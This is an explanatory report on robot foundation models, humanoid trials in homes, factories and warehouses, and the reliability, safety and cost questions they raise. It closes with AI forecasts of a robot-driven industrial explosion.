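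The action expert uses flow matching, which handles the fact that there are often several good ways to do a task. One person picks up a peeler from the left and another from the right, and a network that learned the average of the two movements might reach for the middle and miss. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*. In training, the computer mixes a demonstrated movement *a*₁ with random noise *a*₀ to get *a*ₜ = *t a*₁ + (1 − *t*) *a*₀, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the difference, *a*₁ − *a*₀, from the mixture and the camera images. In use, it starts with fresh noise and repeatedly adjusts it a little in the predicted direction.

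Suppose the noise for one joint is −0.6 and a good movement is 0.4. The difference is 1.0, so five steps of 0.2 take the joint's value through −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.2 to 0.4. Starting from different noise, the network might produce the other way of grasping the peeler, but it should rarely produce a movement halfway between the two.

### Slow planning and fast control

Large networks take time to run. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which is fine for peeling a carrot but much too long for keeping a humanoid balanced. Many developers therefore use a large, slow network to plan and a small, fast one to control the body.

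Figure's *Helix* calls these parts System 2 and System 1. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and System 1 turns the result into movements 200 times a second. If someone moves a cup as the robot reaches for it, System 1 can adjust the reach while the goal from System 2 stays the same. In the next version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 1 controls the whole body and a third layer, System 0, handles balance. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

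Google's Gemini Robotics (2025) runs a large network in a data centre and a small one on the robot. The system takes about a quarter of a second to react, but each response contains a sequence of movements, so the robot still gets 50 commands a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) plans about 10 times a second and produces movement commands 120 times a second.

Fast control doesn't help if the plan is wrong. If the planner misclassifies a closed drawer as open, the robot may move smoothly but push a spoon against the front of the drawer.

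### From RT-2 to π0.5

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) made the vision-language-action model (VLA) well known. It started as a network trained on web images and text, then learned to output robot movements in the same way as words. Each part of a movement, such as how far to go left, became one of 256 tokens. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for Google's earlier RT-1. It could pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, although it hadn't learned that from robot recordings. But it learned no new movements from the web data, and its largest version produced only one to three commands a second.

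Generating a robot's movements one token at a time is slow, because one second of 50 movements with seven numbers each would need 350 tokens. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) used flow matching to generate all 50 movements together, which made jobs such as folding laundry practical.

π0.5 (2025) took robots into homes they had not seen. Only about 400 hours of its data came from wheeled robots doing household tasks, and in the first phase of training 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. Physical Intelligence then retrained the policy with parts of the data missing. The complete version succeeded 94% of the time with unfamiliar objects. Leaving out the web data reduced this to 74%, but made almost no difference in the more familiar tests (82% instead of 83%). Leaving out either of two sets of recordings from other robots did more damage, cutting success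 with unfamiliar objects to 49% and 31%. So web pictures probably helped the robot work out which object the instruction meant, while the other robots' recordings also helped it move.

Gemini Robotics did well on harder movements, but after much more training on each task. Google trained it on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each of six tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box. It succeeded 79% of the time on average, which is strong evidence of dexterity but little evidence that it could do new tasks.

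### π0.7 and the air fryer

In late 2025 Physical Intelligence used trial and error to train separate specialist policies for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It then trained a single policy, π0.7, on data that included the specialists' attempts. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 matched the specialists without extra training for each job, and was faster at folding laundry and building boxes.

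π0.7 could do some tasks that Physical Intelligence had not deliberately taught it, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the company had recorded only the reverse task. Earlier versions tended not to follow such an instruction and instead did what robots usually did in that scene. The image generator was essential for this task because it could give the policy a picture of the food being moved in the unfamiliar direction.

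The best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 failed without guidance but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence found only two related robot recordings in the model's training data. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, one showed a different robot pushing an air fryer closed, and the other a robot putting a plastic bottle inside one.

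This is decent evidence that a policy can combine skills in new ways. But the person supplied the plan, which is a large part of knowing how to use an unfamiliar appliance. Ai and colleagues later trained a planning network on the spoken instructions, and the robot then did about as well by itself as it had with a coach. Teaching a robot by talking to it takes much less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations, though it still requires a person.

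It is also hard to know how new the tasks were. Similar appliances appeared in the videos of people and in outside datasets, and Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are "unseen". They argue that generalisation consists of remixing old skills anyway. In one of their experiments, removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks made π0.7 much worse at new short tasks, while removing a random 20% did far less harm. This supports their view, because variety should have mattered less if the robot had been relying on a few recordings that happened to show the same task.

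Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that once a policy starts to combine skills in new ways, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data", but the published results don't establish that.

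Some policies fail at a task even though they can already make most of the right movements, because the written instruction is not enough to bring them out. Tang and colleagues tested VLAs on tasks that included some the models nearly always failed. A person or a vision-language model gave a rough direction, such as "left", and the researchers ran flow matching backwards to find the noise that would produce roughly that movement. Running it forwards again turned the rough movement into a more careful reach for a nearby object. Less than a minute of training on ten successful runs raised the success rate on some tasks by as much as 95 percentage points.

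### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure's test of September 2026 is the largest published trial of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. The company's earlier robots had worked where it had already collected training data. For example, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots resetting a bedroom in under two minutes, but does not show how they would perform in an unfamiliar home.

For the new policy, Helix 2.5, Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, explains that the robots had learned the three chores elsewhere and got no further training in the test homes. The homes, furniture and objects were new, but the chores were not. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, gives the results for each chore:

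| Chore | Required for success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet the right way round and covering the bed | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

A run also failed if it took too long, and the robot was not fast. In Figure's videos it tidied a room in about a minute and a half but needed more than five minutes for four towels, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

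The all-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look worse at individual movements than it is. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of ending up in the basket, a 40% success rate for the room would mean about 94% for each toy. On the same assumption, 62% for four towels would mean about 89% for each towel. An owner would probably accept a robot that left one toy on the floor, but not one that needed someone to intervene.

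Figure also tested a version without Index, its huge dataset of human behaviour, and that version succeeded only 9% of the time. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) says that the evaluation was blind and none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index. So the human recordings clearly helped. But the weaker version was rather easy to beat, because it started from random numbers and saw only the recordings for its chore. A VLA normally starts from a network that has already learned from web images and text, as Figure's Helix 02 did. Testing Helix 2.5 against a policy that starts this way, in the same homes, would show how much Index adds to what robot makers can already get from the web.

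Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that Figure's robot had failed almost half the time. Sunday's own robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, though 极客公园 notes that the two tests are not directly comparable, since Sunday counted single garments. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, said the results proved that learning by imitation does not generalise at all, because a robot that generalises would work every time. That standard is too strict, since people can generalise and still make mistakes. Figure's robot improved from 9% to 56% in homes it had never entered, which shows generalisation to new homes and objects, but not to new chores. Figure says that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

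### Predicting video together with movement

A VLA can learn to copy a movement without learning its effects. Some developers therefore train policies to predict the next few seconds of video as well as the robot's next movements. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these policies world-action models. To predict the video of a hand pushing a mug, a network has to learn something about how mugs slide and tip over. It can also learn this from videos of people, which contain no robot commands.

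Developers use the predictions in different ways. In UniPi, one network generates a video of the task being completed, and another infers the movements that would produce it. NVIDIA's DreamZero learns to predict video and movement together. NVIDIA based GR00T N2 on DreamZero, and said in March 2026 that GR00T N2 succeeded at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading VLAs. The ratio alone doesn't show how reliable the model is, since a doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

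Generating video takes a lot of computing, and the video may show something the robot can't do. Fast-WAM avoids both problems by learning to predict video during training but not generating any while the robot is working. As a compromise, π0.7 generates a single image of the goal every few seconds.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks robots need this kind of prediction, but without the video. In 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be generally useful. He accepted that the companies could train robots for particular jobs with enough data, but argued that for anything broader, a robot must be able to predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He considers predicting every pixel wasteful, because most visual detail is unpredictable and doesn't matter. Meta's V-JEPA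 2-AC follows this approach, choosing movements by predicting abstract features of the next image.

The developers' robots now do chores in unfamiliar homes and simple tasks that nobody deliberately taught them, which is more than training for particular jobs should allow. In support of LeCun's view, Figure still trained Helix 2.5 separately for each of its three chores, and π0.7 needed coaching to use the air fryer. The two sides have moved closer, because companies such as NVIDIA now build prediction into their policies. They mainly disagree about what a robot should predict. V-JEPA 2-AC has so far shown only fairly simple handling of objects.

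### Tests by outsiders

All the success rates above come from the companies or laboratories that built the policies. They chose the tasks, robots and scoring, and had an interest in the outcome. Outside tests are fewer, and their scores are usually much lower.

Several universities started RoboArena in 2025 to compare policies fairly on real robots. An evaluator chooses any task, runs two policies on it without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The evaluations cover a wide variety of scenes, but they only rank policies against each other, so the top policy can still fail often.

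The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge consisted of 50 long household chores in simulation. The winning team adapted π0.5 using the organisers' demonstrations and scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores.

RoboDojo is another set of simulated tasks. Qin and colleagues give these average success rates for 42 of them:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% |
| DM0.5 | 19.3% |
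| GalaxeaVLA G0.5 | 14.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.9% |
| OpenWAM-α | 11.9% |
| π0.5 | 6.9% |

π0.5 scored 6.9% here, compared with 94% with unfamiliar objects in Physical Intelligence's own test. Some of the gap may come from the simulator, since a policy that learned mostly from real cameras can do badly with computer graphics for reasons that have little to do with housework. The tasks were also different. But a general-purpose robot should cope with tasks that somebody else has chosen, so the low scores count against these policies.

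The winner is also surprising because it is a general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which nobody had fine-tuned for these tasks. It looks at the scene, sends a command for where the gripper should go, looks at the result and corrects itself. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot that has just pulled on a drawer can use a new picture to decide whether to reach inside or pull again, whereas a policy that only imitates may carry on as if the drawer had opened. Astra's result suggests that, on some tasks, noticing and correcting mistakes helps as much as a great deal of robot training. But Astra is slow and expensive to run, so for now a general model is more promising as a planner for a faster policy than as a replacement for one.

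### The embodiment gap

A program written for one PC will usually run on another, but a control policy that works on one robot often fails on a robot with longer arms or a different gripper. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) use "embodiment gap" to mean the gap between a model shared across robots and working movements on a particular robot.

Suppose a policy commands an arm to move its gripper two centimetres towards a cup. The original gripper ends up with its fingers around the cup, but a longer one knocks the cup over. To move the policy to a new robot, engineers may have to connect its plans to skills the robot has and adjust its commands so that they have the intended effect. They may then have to tune the contact forces and decide how the robot should stop and recover when something goes wrong. System integrators have long done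 similar work for industrial robots.

π0.7 provides the best evidence that the gap is shrinking. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry recordings with a pair of small, light arms. It then tried the policy on two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which it had no laundry recordings at all. The robot folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. It also changed its technique. People operating the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the big arms the policy gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited them better.

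For comparison, ten expert operators with an average of 375 hours' experience succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried to fold shirts with the UR5e arms. It is impressive that π0.7 matched them, although they would presumably have improved with practice. π0.7's training data also included other tasks on the same UR5e system, so the policy had to combine a familiar task with a familiar robot, which is easier than controlling a robot it has never used.

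A company can also avoid much of the gap by building identical robots, as Figure does within each model, but redesigning the hand may bring the gap back.

Domae and colleagues want developers to report the work that each new robot required as well as the final success rate. Two policies might both fold 90% of shirts, but one might need an afternoon of calibration and the other a month of new demonstrations. In their survey, they sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by where most of the remaining work lay. Three researchers did this independently and all agreed on only 10, so the placements are rough. In the final version, they placed none of the 21 under safety and recovery. They conclude that stopping safely after a failure, and then carrying on, is not yet a central aim of research on robot foundation models, rather than that the problem is solved.

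## Robots at work: reliability, cost and safety, 2024 to 2026

Factories use millions of robots, but nearly all are programmable arms that repeat one job. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China, and the IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66 (IFR, 2026). In 1981, American manufacturers had about one for every 2,900 production workers.

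Humanoids are the closest thing on sale to a general-purpose robot, and they are still rare. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports a Counterpoint total of more than 38,000 for the first nine months. Most come from China. In 2025 Figure AI and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

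Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites an estimate of 19,100 for the first half of 2026. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that, according to the head of a Chinese industry body, China alone had shipped more than 40,000. The counts may use different definitions of "humanoid", since the term sometimes includes a pair of arms on a wheeled base.

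### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint Research also breaks down the shipments of early 2026 by use. The numbers of robots below come from applying its percentages to 22,000.

| Use | Share | Robots in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and recording training data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, for example in shops | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
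| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

That leaves 3% at most for everything else, including homes. Factories and warehouses took about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months. Fewer than 4,000 of the humanoids may have been doing useful work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

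Most humanoids have therefore gone to buyers who can tolerate mistakes. If a robot falls over while dancing at a shopping centre, somebody picks it up and the show can continue. In a laboratory, a failed attempt can be useful training data. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics took 18%.

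### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The best-documented factory trial took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's humanoid took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, where an ordinary industrial arm welded them. The company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of work and 90,000 parts. The robot had about two seconds to place each part to within 5 millimetres, and the whole cycle was supposed to take 84 seconds.

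At three parts per cycle, loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, so the average cycle took 150 seconds of running time. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, but it did not load parts continuously at the target speed.

Figure aimed for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. In its account, Figure does not report whether the robot met either goal. The two goals are hard to reconcile. A ten-hour shift has room for 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that gets 99% of them right still makes about four mistakes, which a person has to correct unless the robot can. The forearm, which packs wrist motors and electronics into a small, hot space, failed more often than any other part.

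The trial was smaller than Figure's publicity suggested. In February 2025 the company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" at BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task, and that it had worked only outside production hours until March. Assembly Magazine later reported that two robots took part in the 11-month trial.

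In 2026 Figure returned to Spartanburg with a newer robot and a harder job. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* explains that parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) notes that the parts may be rotated or partly hidden. A Unimate could not have handled such parts. But Figure describes the work as a first demonstration and gives no success rate.

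### Moving totes in Georgia

Agility's Digit has worked commercially for longer. It lifts plastic totes (storage boxes) off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot to late 2023 and the commercial agreement to June 2024. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes under that agreement by November 2025.

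This comes to about 270 totes per weekday. A person taking ten seconds over each would finish in 45 minutes. The daily number was probably lower at first, but the average shows how small the operation was. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility had three robots at its main customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, when it sold no robots. Agility also reports 65,000 hours of operation for Digit, so its robots have run for many hours without bringing in much revenue.

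Customers want more humanoid robots. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that GXO plans to add Digit at warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee.

1X's home robot, NEO, has a more varied job, and the cost of its remote operators depends on how often it needs help. If each robot needs help for six minutes an hour, one operator could look after at most ten, and in practice fewer, because some would need help at the same time.

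### How small errors add up

A chore consists of many steps, and one failed step can spoil it. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The table assumes a task of 50 steps that takes five minutes, so a robot does it 96 times in an eight-hour shift.

| Success per step | Success per task | Failures per shift |
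|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 38 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 4 or 5 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 1 every two shifts |
| 99.999% | 99.95% | 1 every 21 shifts |

A robot that completes 99.9% of its steps correctly would need human help every couple of hours, even though it would look excellent in a video. Moravec's industrial customers wanted six months without trouble. At 4,800 steps per shift and 125 shifts in six months, the robot would have to fail less than once in 600,000 steps.

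Robots can reach that level without moving perfectly if they correct their mistakes. If a robot fails at 1% of steps but notices nine out of ten failures and tries again, only about 0.11% of steps go uncorrected, and the task succeeds about 95% of the time. Recovering from nine in ten mistakes therefore helps about as much as making a tenth as many.

This calculation assumes that a second attempt is possible. A robot that misses a towel can reach for it again, but it can't undo breaking a glass. A chatbot's wrong sentence usually does no harm until someone acts on it, and the reader can ask for another answer. AI agents that run software can also do lasting damage, although backups can restore a deleted file.

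A failed movement can also hold up everything that depends on it. A robot may save only a few seconds of labour by placing a panel. If a badly placed panel stopped a line that makes a car every 84 seconds, the factory would lose three or four cars' worth of production during a five-minute repair, unless it had finished parts in reserve.

### Keeping people safe

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers the whole installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds. A robot that is safe holding a sponge may not be safe holding a knife, so a company has to assess the risks of each job. It can then fence the robot off, use sensors that slow or stop the robot when someone approaches, or limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze a person.

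Each method restricts what the robot can do. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second and takes half a second to detect a person and stop. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres and the robot covers up to 0.5. The robot therefore has to begin reacting while the person is still at least 1.3 metres away, which would make it stop constantly in a narrow aisle.

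Limiting a robot's force to protect people also limits what it can lift. ISO's guidance allows about 140 newtons on a trapped hand and 65 on a face, but holding up a 20-kilogram box takes 196 newtons. A robot strong enough to lift the box therefore needs some other way to avoid crushing a hand.

Legged robots are also harder to stop safely. An emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors, which makes an arm bolted to the floor lock in place but may make a two-legged robot fall over. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 5 metres. ISO has been drafting a separate standard for robots that need power to keep their balance.

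Agility launched Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that could work beside people without a safety cage (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). GXO plans to start with the older Digit 4 at its new sites. New Market Pitch says that Digit was the first humanoid to pass a field safety audit by a laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety regulator. But the audit covered a particular workplace, where managers can mark out walkways and train staff, which isn't possible with a two-year-old at home. 1X has tried to reduce the danger by making NEO soft and light, at about 30 kilograms, but this also makes it harder for the robot to do heavy work.

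### The driverless-car precedent

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for a machine that has to move safely among untrained people. In 1987 a van built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself along an empty motorway. Navlab V crossed the United States in 1995, and several cars finished the desert course in 2005. Google started its driverless-car project, now Waymo, in 2009. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

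Self-driving cars took 33 years to get from an empty motorway to a limited public service. That service came 25 years after Navlab V, which did more than 95% of its own driving. On a 2,800-mile trip, that could still leave a person as much as 140 miles to drive, and they would have to be in the car the whole way.

One accident can also undo years of progress. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, normally a safe response to a crash, and dragged her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

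Household robots could take less time. A robot folding towels can move slowly and stop without causing a crash, and today's developers have far better neural networks than Waymo had in 2009. Companies can also start in warehouses and factories, as Goldberg expects. But a household robot has hundreds of jobs, nearly all of which require contact, while a car has one main job, on roads with lanes, signs and traffic rules, and has to avoid touching anything. The precedent is good evidence that the last few percent of reliability can take longer than everything before it, but it isn't enough to estimate how many years robots will need.

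### One machine for each job, or one for all?

A specialised machine needs only the parts for its own job, so it can be cheaper, faster and more reliable. A warehouse robot that carries shelves needs wheels and a lifting platform, but no fingers. IFR counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. KEENON (2026), which sells humanoids and has deployed more than 100,000 service robots, gives its humanoids the flexible tasks and uses specialised machines for frequent deliveries and cleaning.

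The case for general-purpose robots is strongest where no single job takes up much of the day. Suppose a warehouse has five jobs that each take 90 minutes a day. Five specialised machines at $50,000 each would cost $250,000 and stand idle most of the time, while one robot that could do all five jobs would be busy for seven and a half hours. A manufacturer could also sell the same model to thousands of customers, which should bring the price down. And, as humanoid makers argue, customers would not have to redesign the workplace.

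Volume production has already made humanoids fairly cheap. TechRepublic cites a forecast of almost 60,000 humanoids and $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026, or about $27,000 each. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, an average industrial robot costs about $31,000, usually without fixtures and integration, which is close to the price of an average humanoid.

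But many of these humanoids are small models for shows and classrooms. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, though the price may include software and support. The order comes from a single customer with ties to the company, so it is weak evidence of what other warehouses would pay.

The payback formula that factories used for the first industrial robots shows how much speed and reliability matter. In an invented example, a humanoid costs $30,000 and works half as fast as an employee who costs $50,000 a year. It replaces $25,000 of labour a year and needs $10,000 of upkeep, so it saves $15,000 a year and pays for itself in two years. If an employee has to spend a fifth of the working day helping it, the yearly saving falls to $5,000 and payback takes six years. The same robot at $300,000 would take 20 years to pay for itself, even if it needed no help.

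The savings on integration have yet to appear. At Flowery Branch, Agility's software has to coordinate Digit with the wheeled robots and conveyors, and it includes tools for mapping the building and defining the work. Legs add little on a flat warehouse floor. Digit and Figure 02 did one job each, so neither customer got the main benefit of a general-purpose robot, the ability to switch jobs. In both places the humanoid filled a gap between specialised machines, much as the first Unimates did. BMW calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation.

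GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if the trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics says humanoids must meet ISO safety standards and match human productivity to be used more widely.

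## Robots that build robots in AI forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Few of the humanoids sold by 2026 did useful work in factories. Even so, several AI forecasters have argued since 2023 that once robots can do factory work, they will build more robots and factories, and the physical economy could then double every year or faster. This argument extends von Neumann's idea of a self-copying machine to an entire economy.

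### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives its name to a period of very fast physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over office work and AI research first, because those tasks have more training data and need no physical equipment. Industry would then speed up in three stages.

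| Stage | What changes | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI tells manual workers and their managers what to do | Physical output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots replace people in making robots and factories | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines build most things | Doubling in days or weeks |

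The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three rough numbers. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. AI would close these gaps by watching workers through cameras and microphones and advising them as they worked. If AI also took over office jobs, the people who lost them could double the manual workforce. Together these give 12, rounded down to 10 in the note.

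In an online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objected that the gain could be much larger if a few workers are many times better than the rest. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, replied that most studies don't find differences that large. The estimate seems more likely to be too high than too low. Firms are often more productive because they have better machines, which advice can't supply, and doubling the number of workers would require more equipment.

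Davidson and Hadshar estimate the one-year doubling time in two ways. First, they divide the value of the equipment and buildings in American manufacturing, $5.4 trillion, by the value manufacturing added in 2022, $2.6 trillion. At that rate, factories would take about two years to add as much value as their equipment and buildings are worth. Better management by AI might make factories two to four times as productive, which would reduce the estimate to a year or less.

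The second route starts from how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years. Doubling the number of robots every few months would require new factories almost at once, and building them in a hurry is expensive. Those corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Not having to pay human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

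Both routes treat a dollar's worth of any product as if it could become a dollar's worth of robot, although a biscuit factory, for example, can't make motors. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and at one point they put the first doubling at "a few years" instead.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, production has to double between one and five times before costs halve. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling, which halves them after about three. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so some physical limit has to stop the process.

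Davidson and Hadshar use animals to guess at that limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But rats rely on food that something else has grown, and they can produce only more rats. Nobody has built a microscopic machine that could make a wide range of products, so the third stage is much more speculative than the second.

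### An economy as a self-copying machine

In a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found a better way to estimate the doubling time. He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In work separate from his constructor, von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, points out that the zero-wage case can describe an automated economy in which robots produce robots.

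An invented economy with two industries illustrates the method. One industry makes materials, and the other makes machines, including the robots that do all the work.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines needed | $2.00 | $1.00 |

A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

1. If the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year, it uses up $40 of materials.
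2. The materials industry has to produce $50, because it uses $10 of its own output and has $40 left to sell.
3. Together they need $100 + $100 = $200 of machines.
4. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 are extra. The stock of machines therefore grows at 80/200, or 40% a year.

At a continuous growth rate of *g*, the doubling time is 0.693/*g*, here about 1.7 years. If people took half of the extra machines for their own use, growth would fall to 20% and the doubling time would rise to about 3.5 years.

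With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes the equation *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*. The vector *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* gives the goods each one uses up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment each one needs. Only one mix of industries with every output above zero satisfies the equation, and its *g* is the maximum growth rate.

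Binder applied this to about 400 American industries, using 2017 data. If labour were free and factories ran their current hours, *g* would be 0.61 and output would double in 1.1 years. The next table assumes factories run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, and adds one complication at a time.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
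| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings take 6 months to start producing, equipment 1 month | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost continuously in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. With factories running around the clock, the economy would still double in about a year and a half even if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

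Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. It also makes too little machinery for fast growth. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the change would take if people's consumption stayed at its present level. Energy output, which he uses as a measure of the whole economy, would take 4.3 years to double at current working hours, then 1.9 years to double again. If factories ran around the clock, the number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year.

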